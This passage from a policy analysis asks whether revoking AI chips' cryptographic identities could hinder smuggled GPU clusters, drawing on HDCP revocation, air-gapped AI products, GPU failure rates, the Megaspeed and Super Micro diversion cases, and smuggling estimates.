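The list comes in a signed file called a system renewability message, which publishers can include on discs or in broadcasts. The player verifies the signature and stores the new list if its version number is higher than that of the list it already holds. A newly released disc can therefore make a player that has never been online stop sending protected content to a television it has worked with for years, including content from older discs. The television will still show anything that comes without HDCP, such as a home video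 from a camera.

The relying party here is the player in the owner's home. It enforces the revocation list against the owner's wishes because the manufacturer built it to do so under its licence from the body that runs HDCP. By contrast, the operator is free to modify Nvidia's local verifier.

HDCP revocation therefore has two requirements that the four conditions leave implicit. The player must keep receiving new material, because a household that watches only its old discs never gets a newer list. The player must also be built to store the list and act on it. AACS media key blocks avoid the second requirement, but only for new discs.

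### The harvesters from Melitopol

In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of the machines went to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, and people in Ukraine followed the journey using the machines' satellite positioning. CNN's source, an unnamed local businessman, said the thieves then found they couldn't start the harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely.

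The account gives little technical detail and leaves open whether the dealer or the manufacturer sent the command. If it is right, no third party had to check anything. The harvesters had a communications link for remote monitoring and controls that would obey a lock command, so whoever held the authority could lock them directly. The Russians didn't need Deere's services to harvest wheat, but the lock still kept them from using the machines. CNN's source did expect them to make some money from spare parts, as phone thieves do.

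Phones can work this way too. Dion Price, chief executive of the security company Trustonic, told the parliamentary committee that his company can lock or unlock an enrolled phone anywhere in the world within 30 seconds if the phone has a signal. Trustonic does this for more than 70 companies across 35 countries, and many of those companies sell phones on credit. But it has to enrol a phone when someone first turns it on, so it can't add phones already in use. Remote locking also gives attackers a new target, and the GSMA has warned that centralised "kill switches" could put users at greater risk.

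### How far the comparison carries over

| Device | Who checks | What the checker controls | What the device can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen phone | Each network that uses the list | Calls, texts and mobile data on that network | Use Wi-Fi; work normally on networks that do not use the list |
| Banned Switch 2 | Nintendo | Online play, the shop and game downloads | Run complete games offline |
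| Revoked disc player | Nobody at the time of play; the publisher excludes it in advance | The media key for new discs | Play older discs |
| Revoked television | The player connected to it | Protected video | Show unprotected video |
| Locked harvester | Nobody; the sender commands the machine | The machine itself | Provide spare parts |
| Revoked AI chip in a closed cluster | Nobody with power over the operator | Nothing the operator needs | All its usual work |

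The consumer systems work because device owners keep needing service or content from someone else. A phone is for communicating, so a user who loses access to the mobile network loses much of what they paid for. The chips in a cluster communicate mainly with each other, over cables and switches that the operator owns, so they can train a model without access to an outside network.

An AI cluster also needs far less new material than a film collection does. Blu-ray buyers want new films, and each new disc can deliver a revocation to their players. The operator of a closed cluster can use the same training data and weights for as long as they remain useful. The operator will occasionally install new software, and GPU software updates could in principle carry revocation data as discs do, but the chips or their software would have to be built to act on it.

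The buyers also differ. Thieves sell stolen phones to many people who expect a normal phone, and one that can't join the local network will disappoint most of them. A firm building a cluster from diverted chips can plan for the loss of outside services before it spends any money. It may have chosen to work in isolation anyway, for example to protect its models from theft.

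## Air-gapped AI systems and what they need from outside

Companies already sell AI systems that run with no outside connection, and governments buy them for classified work. The suppliers document what these systems need from outside and how often, which is good evidence on whether a self-contained cluster would ever have to contact a verifier.

### Lawful products that run offline

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud software that customers run in their own buildings. One edition is air-gapped and needs no connection to Google, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Google surveys the site for space, power and cooling, and a hardware company then ships the equipment in finished racks. The customer downloads the software elsewhere, carries it in on a portable drive, and uses a checksum to confirm that the files arrived intact. The product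 page, *Google Distributed Cloud*, describes this edition as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity".

Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, became generally available on the air-gapped edition in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Sambi (2026), the Google vice-president responsible for the product, says it is fully disconnected and runs on purpose-built hardware that Google supplies.

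US agencies are among the customers. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced that an air-gapped version of Google's cloud could host the intelligence agencies' Secret and Top Secret work. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the services that the Defense Information Systems Agency has provisionally authorised for the department's classified work. The US Air Force has deployed a rugged, transportable version, which Kobuke, of Google's public-sector business, describes as suited to small teams with poor or no communications.

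None of these sites could respond to the network-timing location checks that Avellar and Grunewald propose, so a rule that treated a missing response as a sign of smuggling would also flag lawful customers.

Customers of the air-gapped edition still receive updates. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 release notes* list a fix for a fault that stopped customers from creating two types of GPU virtual machine on newly reprovisioned servers. A site without that release could presumably keep using its existing virtual machines.

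Nvidia's *Air-Gap Deployment* describes how to run the company's packaged language models offline in two phases. In the first, the customer uses account credentials on a machine with internet access to download the model and the software that serves it. The customer also collects supporting software, which can include the GPU Operator, Nvidia's tool for installing and managing GPU drivers across a cluster. Everything goes into an archive that can be carried on a USB drive. In the second phase, the isolated machine loads everything from local storage, without account keys or outbound network access.

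For a stricter test of the installation, NVIDIA suggests blocking all outbound traffic, restarting the software and sending the model a short prompt. A system that passes has started and answered without contacting an outside verifier. Under one installation option, a site needs to fetch certain files from a connected machine only once, unless it loses its stored copies.

Licences are the closest thing these products have to a deadline. Nvidia says its business software suite, AI Enterprise, runs "with or without a valid license server connection". The company requires its licensing system only for the drivers that share GPUs among virtual machines. For those drivers, a site can run its own licence server with no link to Nvidia. Administrators download licence files from Nvidia's portal and upload them by hand. In current versions, each licence server file is valid for three years from the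 date of download, so a site that shares its GPUs this way has to return to the portal at least every three years, with a customer account. The procedure does not include a signed report from a GPU.

### What a closed cluster has to bring in

A cluster bought through smugglers has no such supplier relationship, but it has most of the same needs.

| Need | One-off or recurring | Can a file on a disk meet it? | Does the supplier see the chip's identity? |
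|---|---|---|---|
| Open model weights | One-off for each model | Yes | No |
| Weights locked to attested chips | Once, or at every restart | Only with a key from the owner | Yes |
| Training data | One-off for each training run | Yes | No |
| Drivers and firmware | Recurring, but can be postponed | Yes | Not at present |
| Software licences | Recurring for some products | Yes | No, but it sees the customer's account |
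| Spare chips | Recurring | No | Often, from the serial number |
| Repair by the maker | Recurring | No | Yes |
| Engineering help | Mostly during set-up and changes | Partly | Possibly, from logs or a visit |
| Paying customers | Recurring, if the operator sells computing | No | Only if the customer asks for attestation |
| Electricity | Constant | No | No |

Electricity is the need an operator can least postpone, and a power company has no reason to ask which chips the operator is running. A government could order the supply cut without revoking a certificate.

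Drivers and firmware are the most regular point of contact with the chip's maker. An ordinary driver is the same file for everyone, so Nvidia can't tell from a download which chips will use it. Nvidia could change this by requiring a signed report before each download, or by encrypting each update for particular chips. A revoked chip would then stay on the last version it received, but it could still do any work that already ran on that version. The operator would be affected only if they wanted something new or hit a serious bug.

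Serious bugs do occur. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues describe one in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). While they were training on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta, a firmware fault made a growing number of storage drives stop accepting new data. An isolated operator with the same drives would have to find corrected firmware or replace the drives. But its supplier would be the drive maker, which has no reason or occasion to check Nvidia's certificates.

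Engineering help is harder to bring into an air-gapped cluster than files, which can be carried in on a disk. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a Korean project that trained a model on 504 Nvidia B200 chips. Five organisations, including Lablup, Nvidia's Korean office and the storage supplier, shared one monitoring system. Together they diagnosed a storage bottleneck that appeared at about 60 servers but not in tests on two to four. Lablup believes that no single team could have isolated the cause. Training speed also fell 22%, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, when engineers went from 16 servers to 60, and they had to retune the software to recover it. A closed cluster without outside help could be slower for months, but it would still run.

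The maker can inspect a chip most closely when it comes in for repair. The maker can then read the serial number and the certificate, and can refuse to send the chip back. How much this matters depends on how often chips break.

### Open weights and weights behind a key

A few years ago, an isolated operator that wanted a model near the frontier would have had to train or steal one. Now anyone can download the weights of open models such as Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In late 2026, the best open models are still some months behind the strongest public closed ones.

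An operator needs to download such a model only once, and can use any computer to do it. The download site receives an internet address and perhaps account details, but no information about the chips that will run the model. Neither Moonshot nor a government can recall copies afterwards.

The owner of a closed model can keep much more control by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to chips that pass attestation. The encrypted file can then travel on any disk, because it is useless without the key. The owner sends the key in a form that only the protected part of the attested machine can read. A revoked chip fails attestation, so its operator doesn't get the key and can't read the file.

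How long an approval lasts depends on where the machine keeps the key. If the machine may store the key permanently, an approval from May still works after a revocation in July. If the key disappears when the power goes off, the machine needs approval again at every restart, so a revoked chip loses access to the model at its next reboot.

*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a product that may work in the second way. Cirrascale Cloud Services offers Gemini on a disconnected Dell appliance that has eight Nvidia GPUs and is protected by confidential computing. According to the headline, the model will "vanish when you pull the plug".

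Locking weights to attested chips is awkward in an air-gapped building because the device that approves restarts must also be inside. The device can act on a new revocation only after someone brings in an updated list, and the model's owner would have to trust the customer to do that or send its own staff. This is less of a problem for Google, which certifies the appliance and can decide before delivery which hardware and customers to accept. If an operator asked Google to put Gemini on diverted chips, Google could refuse because it did not supply the hardware, without checking a certificate.

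Open models also reduce what an owner can achieve by refusing. If an open model can do nearly all of the operator's work, the share that depends on the closed model (w in the earlier sum) is close to zero, however strict the owner's checks are.

### Ten thousand chips with no spares

Chips break, and their replacements have to be delivered physically, not as files. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a university supercomputing centre in Illinois. Operators replaced four of the 448 A100s in 895 days and two of the 608 H100s in 146 days. That is six replacements in 11.7 million chip-hours, or about 1,335 chip-years, a rate of 0.45% a year.

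If a fraction f of the surviving chips fails permanently each year, a cluster that starts with 10,000 chips and no spares has 10,000 × (1 − f)⁴ left after four years. About 9,820 remain at a failure rate of 0.45%, and about 8,150 remain even at 5%, which is more than ten times the Illinois rate. To keep all 10,000 places filled for four years, an operator would need about 180 replacements at the lower rate and 2,000 at the higher one.

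With only six replacements, standard statistical methods give a range of about 0.2% to 1% a year for the true rate. The H100s had a higher rate than the A100s, at 0.83% a year against 0.37%, but only two H100s were replaced, so the difference could be chance. The chips were also fairly lightly used, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. A cluster that trains models around the clock would work its chips harder.

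Reports from large training clusters give far more alarming figures, but most of these figures count interruptions. A training job spread over thousands of chips usually stops when one malfunctions, even if that chip works again after a restart. In Illinois, Cui and colleagues counted 16,642 critical errors alongside the six replacements.

The newer data follow the same pattern. Lablup recorded 17 failures among its 504 chips in 55 days, or 22 a year for every 100 chips. Ten of the failures came with an Nvidia error code, and the prescribed remedy for each of those codes is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. The operators kept three of their 63 servers as spares. Three problem servers accounted for more than half of the times they held a server out of a training job.

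Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers at Meta. Faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory were the most common cause. The job still spent 95% to 97% of its time training. The researchers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven machines.

Studies disagree on what share of interruptions a simple restart will fix. *Leto* (2026) cites 22.7%, from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73%, from a study of 256 GPUs. The remaining failures needed anything from a reset to a new part, so neither figure gives the share of chips lost.

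This confusion probably explains the most widely quoted failure rate. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* gives it as 9% a year, based on Meta's work on its Llama model, which would reduce 10,000 chips to about 6,860 in four years. But Meta's published count for Llama 3 was 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about 17 a year for every 100 GPUs. The 9% seems to come from the roughly half of those interruptions that Meta blamed on GPUs and their memory, and many of those GPUs may have returned to service the same day.

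*DumpsterCluster* (2026) finds that running old hardware without vendor support is workable. However, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If every failure permanently removed a chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 3,800 left after four years at the lower rate and 850 at the higher. That surely overstates the loss, since "hardware" covers more than GPUs and a vendor's repair may just be a new cable. Still, IBM's experience suggests that some operators rely heavily on their vendors.

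The other comes from Titan, a US government supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on a study of Titan for an average GPU life of about 2.8 years and a failure rate of roughly 0.3 a year. Losing 30% of the remaining chips annually would leave about 2,400 of 10,000 after four years. Titan's GPUs are several generations old, and the replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, so this is a pessimistic bound. Titan also shows that a whole batch of chips can be unreliable, and an operator with no supplier could not replace them.

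Evidence from ageing chips is more encouraging for the operator. According to Goedecke's blog post on GPU lifespans, the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Amazon may have replaced GPUs inside those servers, so the claim shows only that the fleet as a whole is still worth running.

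*DumpsterCluster* describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a model older than the A100, that served language models for a year without vendor support. Its operators screened and stress-tested the chips first. They logged 50 recoverable incidents, which typically needed only a service restart or a reboot. The paper warns that an organisation without vendor support must learn to diagnose and repair its own hardware or accept replacing more of it, though a well-funded closed cluster could afford either.

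For recent chips, a permanent loss of 0.5% to 5% a year seems a reasonable range, with the upper end chosen for caution. Refusing spares and repairs would shrink a closed cluster slowly. At 5% a year, the cluster would take about 13 years to lose half its chips.

### How quickly a closed cluster loses its value

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that enforcers don't need to stop diverted chips, because the chips in a closed cluster will become irrelevant with time. On this view, even if the chips keep working, the software falls behind, and an operator cut off from suppliers can't keep up as better chips come into use elsewhere.

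Market prices support the critic. An analyst quoted by Gulf News estimates that AI chips lose 85% to 90% of their value within three to four years, or between 38% and 54% a year. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, explains that a working chip can become nearly worthless because each new generation does more computing per watt. In a data centre with limited power, a new chip would earn several times the revenue from the electricity an old one uses. Eventually the old chip may not earn enough to pay for its power and cooling.

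Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measured how long chips stay in use for the largest training runs. It counted from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. For five chip designs, starting with the V100, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. These figures slightly overstate the time in use, because developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it. A buyer who got a typical chip 18 months after its release would have a little over two years to use it for such runs.

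The software in an air-gapped cluster also becomes outdated. New models may use number formats that older chips don't support, or need more memory than those chips have. New drivers eventually drop support for old hardware. A language model with frozen weights has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies newer documents.

These drawbacks are serious, but how much they matter depends on what the operator wants. If it wants to run one model for a fixed purpose, such as translating intercepted messages or writing routine code, the software will keep working as long as nobody changes it, and output will fall only as chips fail. At the loss rates above, the cluster still produces 82% to 98% of its original output in its fourth year.

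Falling prices don't contradict this. Old chips are cheap because buyers can get newer ones, and CITP's argument also assumes that the owner could use the same space and power for newer chips. An operator shut out of the legal market may be unable to get them, which would make its old chips worth more to it than the market price suggests. It still has to pay for electricity, but a government or a company with a strategic purpose may be willing to run chips that a commercial operator would scrap.

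An operator that wants to keep up with the frontier is in a much weaker position. It needs new models or the data and methods to train them, new software to run them and, every few years, new chips. Everything except the chips can come in on disks, so an air gap slows it but doesn't block it. For open models, the delay could be as short as the time it takes to download the weights, carry them in and get them working. Without new chips, though, the cluster's training runs would probably stop being among the largest about four years after its chips were released, and sooner if its rivals were expanding quickly.

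Most of this decline would happen without revocation, because lawfully bought chips age at the same speed and also have to be replaced. Revocation adds to the loss only where a supplier checks the certificate and withholds a repair, an update or a model. It doesn't stop the operator from buying newer chips, because each new chip comes with its own certificate, which nobody has yet had a reason to revoke.

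## Megaspeed and other diversion cases

An issuer can revoke a diverted chip only after someone identifies it. The evidence on diversion comes mostly from US prosecutions, press investigations and trade records, and nearly all of it concerns Nvidia chips bound for China. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, says in an interview (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that indictments and journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes.

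Chinese companies get access to restricted chips in two main ways, as Grunewald explains in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Some rent time on chips in other countries, and others use chips smuggled into China. A customer who rents a chip could check its certificate, but a smuggled chip may stay in its new owner's building, where nobody ever requires one. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, rented chips to Chinese companies, and US officials suspect that it also smuggled some into China.

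### Megaspeed from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to block sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes what followed, drawing on New York Times reporting. Three weeks later, in November, a holding company owned by Megaspeed executive Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly formed Singaporean company. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner four days after the transfer. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

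Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, committed to being Megaspeed's anchor customer. Megaspeed then raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips, which suppliers could ship without a licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. According to Grunewald, Alibaba also reportedly lent Megaspeed money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion. Renting chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies was generally legal at the time.

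Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), a digest of press coverage, says that US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then chief executive, that same month. But Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies that had bought them. McGuire suggests that one of these may have been Aivres, the US affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Nvidia's list had the same weakness as a revoked certificate, because it only had an effect when sellers checked it and refused to sell.

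In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but did not say how many were in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

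Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive US goods. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then faced questions from Congress. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) reports that a private House interview was scheduled for 1 December and a public Senate hearing for 3 December. The hearings also concerned his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him.

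In a statement to Congress, Huang said Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*. In McGuire's account of the Senate hearing, Huang claimed he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. That wording implies that Megaspeed did divert chips, which Huang's statement had denied. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received, and he gave no clear answer. According to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, which may eventually show which chips went where.

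The purchases, the rentals to Chinese companies and the Entity List entry are well documented, but the smuggling is only alleged. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. The Justice Department was still conducting a criminal investigation in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). On the day of the House interview, EconoTimes wrote that public records did not establish illegal diversion.

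### Could revocation have stopped Megaspeed?

Revoking the chips Megaspeed rented out would have denied almost no work, even though they were networked and had an outside user, two features that favor revocation. That user, Alibaba, could have asked for an attestation and checked the certificates. But it wanted the computing power and had reportedly lent money to get it, so it had no reason to refuse a revoked chip. In the earlier calculation, w is close to 1 because Megaspeed depended on its customers, but h is close to zero.

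Other outsiders had more reason to act. The data-centre operators could have refused to host the servers, and Nvidia could have withdrawn its support. Neither needed a certificate to do this, since both knew who their customer was.

An audit should show which chips to revoke if it records their serial numbers, because the issuer can subtract the chips it found from the chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's description of Nvidia cataloguing servers and racks "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs", which suggests that Nvidia counted machines and calculated the number of chips from them. Whether it also recorded the chips' serial numbers is not public.

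Revoking chips right after the audit could also have been a mistake. If Nvidia had revoked the 50,000 missing chips in late 2025, and if its later statement is correct, most of them would have been in Megaspeed's warehouses.

### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

Super Micro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's GPUs. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with it, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The prosecutors allege that the scheme sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which they call Company-1 in the indictment. Grunewald names a Bangkok firm, OBON, as the reported recipient. He notes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

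The prosecutors specify only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025. They also allege, however, that Company-1's suppliers and brokers diverted most of what it ordered. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth was diverted. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the defendants prepared for inspections by setting up non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China. They put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. In written testimony to the House science committee in 2025, Gregory Allen cited a report by The Information about a similar, earlier trick, in which smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached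 them to other servers before an inspection.

A copied sticker can put a diverted server's serial number on a dummy or another working server. An inspector who relies on the stickers will record the diverted machines as present, and the maker will have no reason to revoke their identities. Requiring each machine to sign a challenge would expose the trick, because a dummy can't sign anything and another server would sign with the wrong key.

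After the indictment, the chips should have been fairly easy to identify, because Super Micro presumably knows which servers it sold to Company-1 and which GPUs it installed in them. But some of those servers had been in China for ten months by then. There is no public information about who their final users are or whether the machines are online, and there is no sign that Nvidia has revoked the GPUs' certificates.

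### Universities, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Some end users are easier to name. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, paying $1.7 million in total. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. The suppliers were companies without the proper credentials, which sold the chips as part of larger contracts.

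Fifty-six chips would fill seven standard eight-GPU servers, enough for a laboratory but far too few for a large training run. Kondi expects the true volume to be much higher, since the search covered about six months and counted only chips named in the documents. University servers are probably online, but their owners have no obvious need to prove the chips' identity to an outsider. As far as the published findings show, investigators in this case know the buyer but not the serial numbers.

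The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, is closer to the closed cluster in the original argument. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. It said intermediaries had installed the servers in data centres outside China, let them pass inspection, then dismantled them and shipped the parts to China. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the story.

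If the report is right, DeepSeek trains its own models on smuggled chips, and no landlord or customer needs to approve them. The public can use its models online, but chatbot users don't check the certificates of the chips that run it. The inspectors who saw the servers before the move were the last outsiders with a practical chance to check them. No list of the chips' serial numbers is public.

Chips inside China can also be rented. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which got them from an offshoot of an internet alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, Moonshot could check the servers as a customer, but it would have chosen them knowing that Nvidia could not legally sell them in China.

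| Case | Status of the claim | How the chips were used | Who could have checked | Serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Rentals documented; smuggling alleged and denied | Rented from Southeast Asia; use of any smuggled chips unknown | Alibaba, data-centre operators, Nvidia | Nvidia may have them from sales and audit records |
| Super Micro | Charged, not proved | Unknown after arrival in China | Inspectors at Company-1's site | Probably in Super Micro's sales records |
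| Chinese universities | Found in procurement records | Unknown | Probably nobody outside | Not public |
| DeepSeek | Press report | Training its own models | Inspectors, before the move | Not public |
| Moonshot | Press report of filings; disputed | Rented inside China | Moonshot | Not public |

### Estimates of the total

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers infer the total from cases and market listings. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 GPUs for whole servers and 400 for cards. These figures imply a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS combined similar evidence with press reports in a statistical model for 2024. The newsletter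 ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling to China in two ways, since a smuggled chip must both leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China. For the first step, it added up alleged diversions, allowed for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up the result to cover undetected schemes. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese vendors by how much each sells, then allowed for chips that bypass vendors. It then combined the two results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate.

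| Chips smuggled into China, median (90% range) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years | | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| Both years, in H100-equivalents | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

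The last row converts each chip into the number of H100s with the same computing power. Tavenner gives an estimate of "over 450,000" chips for the two years without naming its source. The estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is in H100-equivalents, so its closeness to Tavenner's estimate doesn't show that the two agree.

Undetected smuggling is the main reason the ranges are so wide. Suppose known schemes brought 150,000 H100-equivalents into China. If investigators and journalists have detected 80% of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000, but if they have detected only 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers both rates plausible, and its median estimate is 25%.

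Two cases make up almost 90% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 and Megaspeed's missing chips for another 111,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China, so Nvidia's later statement would lower the estimate without invalidating it.

Newer evidence points the other way. Grunewald cites reporting by The Information that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, though it is unclear how many were Megaspeed's. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third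 country, but this gap is large.

Revocation would probably have no effect on most of these chips. Epoch AI's total counts only chips physically moved into China, not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, and buyers on its grey market know, or could easily guess, how the chips got there. They have little reason to refuse a chip because its American maker has revoked its identity. The number of these chips in air-gapped clusters is unknown. But even if a tenth of the 466,000 chips served customers who insisted on an unrevoked certificate, which seems high, about 420,000 would be unaffected.

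### Finding the right certificates

The earlier calculation assumed that the issuer had already revoked the operator's chips. In that example, an operator that did all its work through one checking host lost 81% of that work on average. A fuller calculation multiplies this loss by d, the share of diverted chips that the issuer has identified. If d is 0.25, Epoch AI's median estimate of the share of smuggling that anyone has detected, the average loss across such operators falls to about 20%.

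That is still optimistic, because investigators can detect a scheme without knowing which chips it involved. Feldgoise lists the ways BIS finds diversion: trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and site checks abroad. Most of these lead to a company or a shipment. A chip may have passed from Nvidia to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reached the buyer. Investigators would have to trace it back to the server maker, find out which GPUs went into which server, then have Nvidia match each GPU to its certificate.

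The issuer could avoid some of this work by revoking the identity of every chip sold to a suspect company, since it would know most of the serial numbers from the first sale. But the Megaspeed audit illustrates the harm a mistaken revocation could do, and the issuer would also revoke the identities of any chips that a lawful company had bought second-hand. Smaller sales are harder to trace. Epoch AI cites a New York Times report of vendors in China selling 200 or 300 chips at a time, and only the vendor may have a record of which chips were in each order.

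### Arrests, seizures and blacklists

Prosecutors have had some success against the people who move chips. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since 2025 that follow the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork. In the Super Micro case, US authorities arrested a company executive. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty.

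Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty, and its plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that the wider investigation had led to the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Seizing chips can keep them out of a closed cluster, which revoking their identities cannot do.

None of these cases includes a reported recovery of chips from a working Chinese data centre, and the 1,776 H100s may well still be running. Arrests don't take computing power away from anyone who already has it, though they can reduce future smuggling. Epoch AI suggests that the disruption of several large operations may already have done so.

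The Entity List resembles a revocation list for companies. Adding Megaspeed to it changed nothing inside Megaspeed's chips, but US law obliges suppliers to act on the list. The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Anyone who wants to send them items subject to US export rules, including new chips and spare parts, needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Enforcers can apply the listing using a company's name, without knowing the serial numbers of its chips.

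Changing a company's name or forming a new subsidiary is easier than changing a chip's key. Megaspeed moved to a Singaporean parent within weeks of a rule change. A listing can still seriously damage a company that has customers, landlords and lenders, but it has little effect on an operator in China that gets its chips from smugglers, because that operator has already lost lawful access to them.

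### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, US export rules restricted shipping AI chips to China but not renting Chinese companies access to them over a network. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power this way was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that could not be shipped to it without a licence.

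A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

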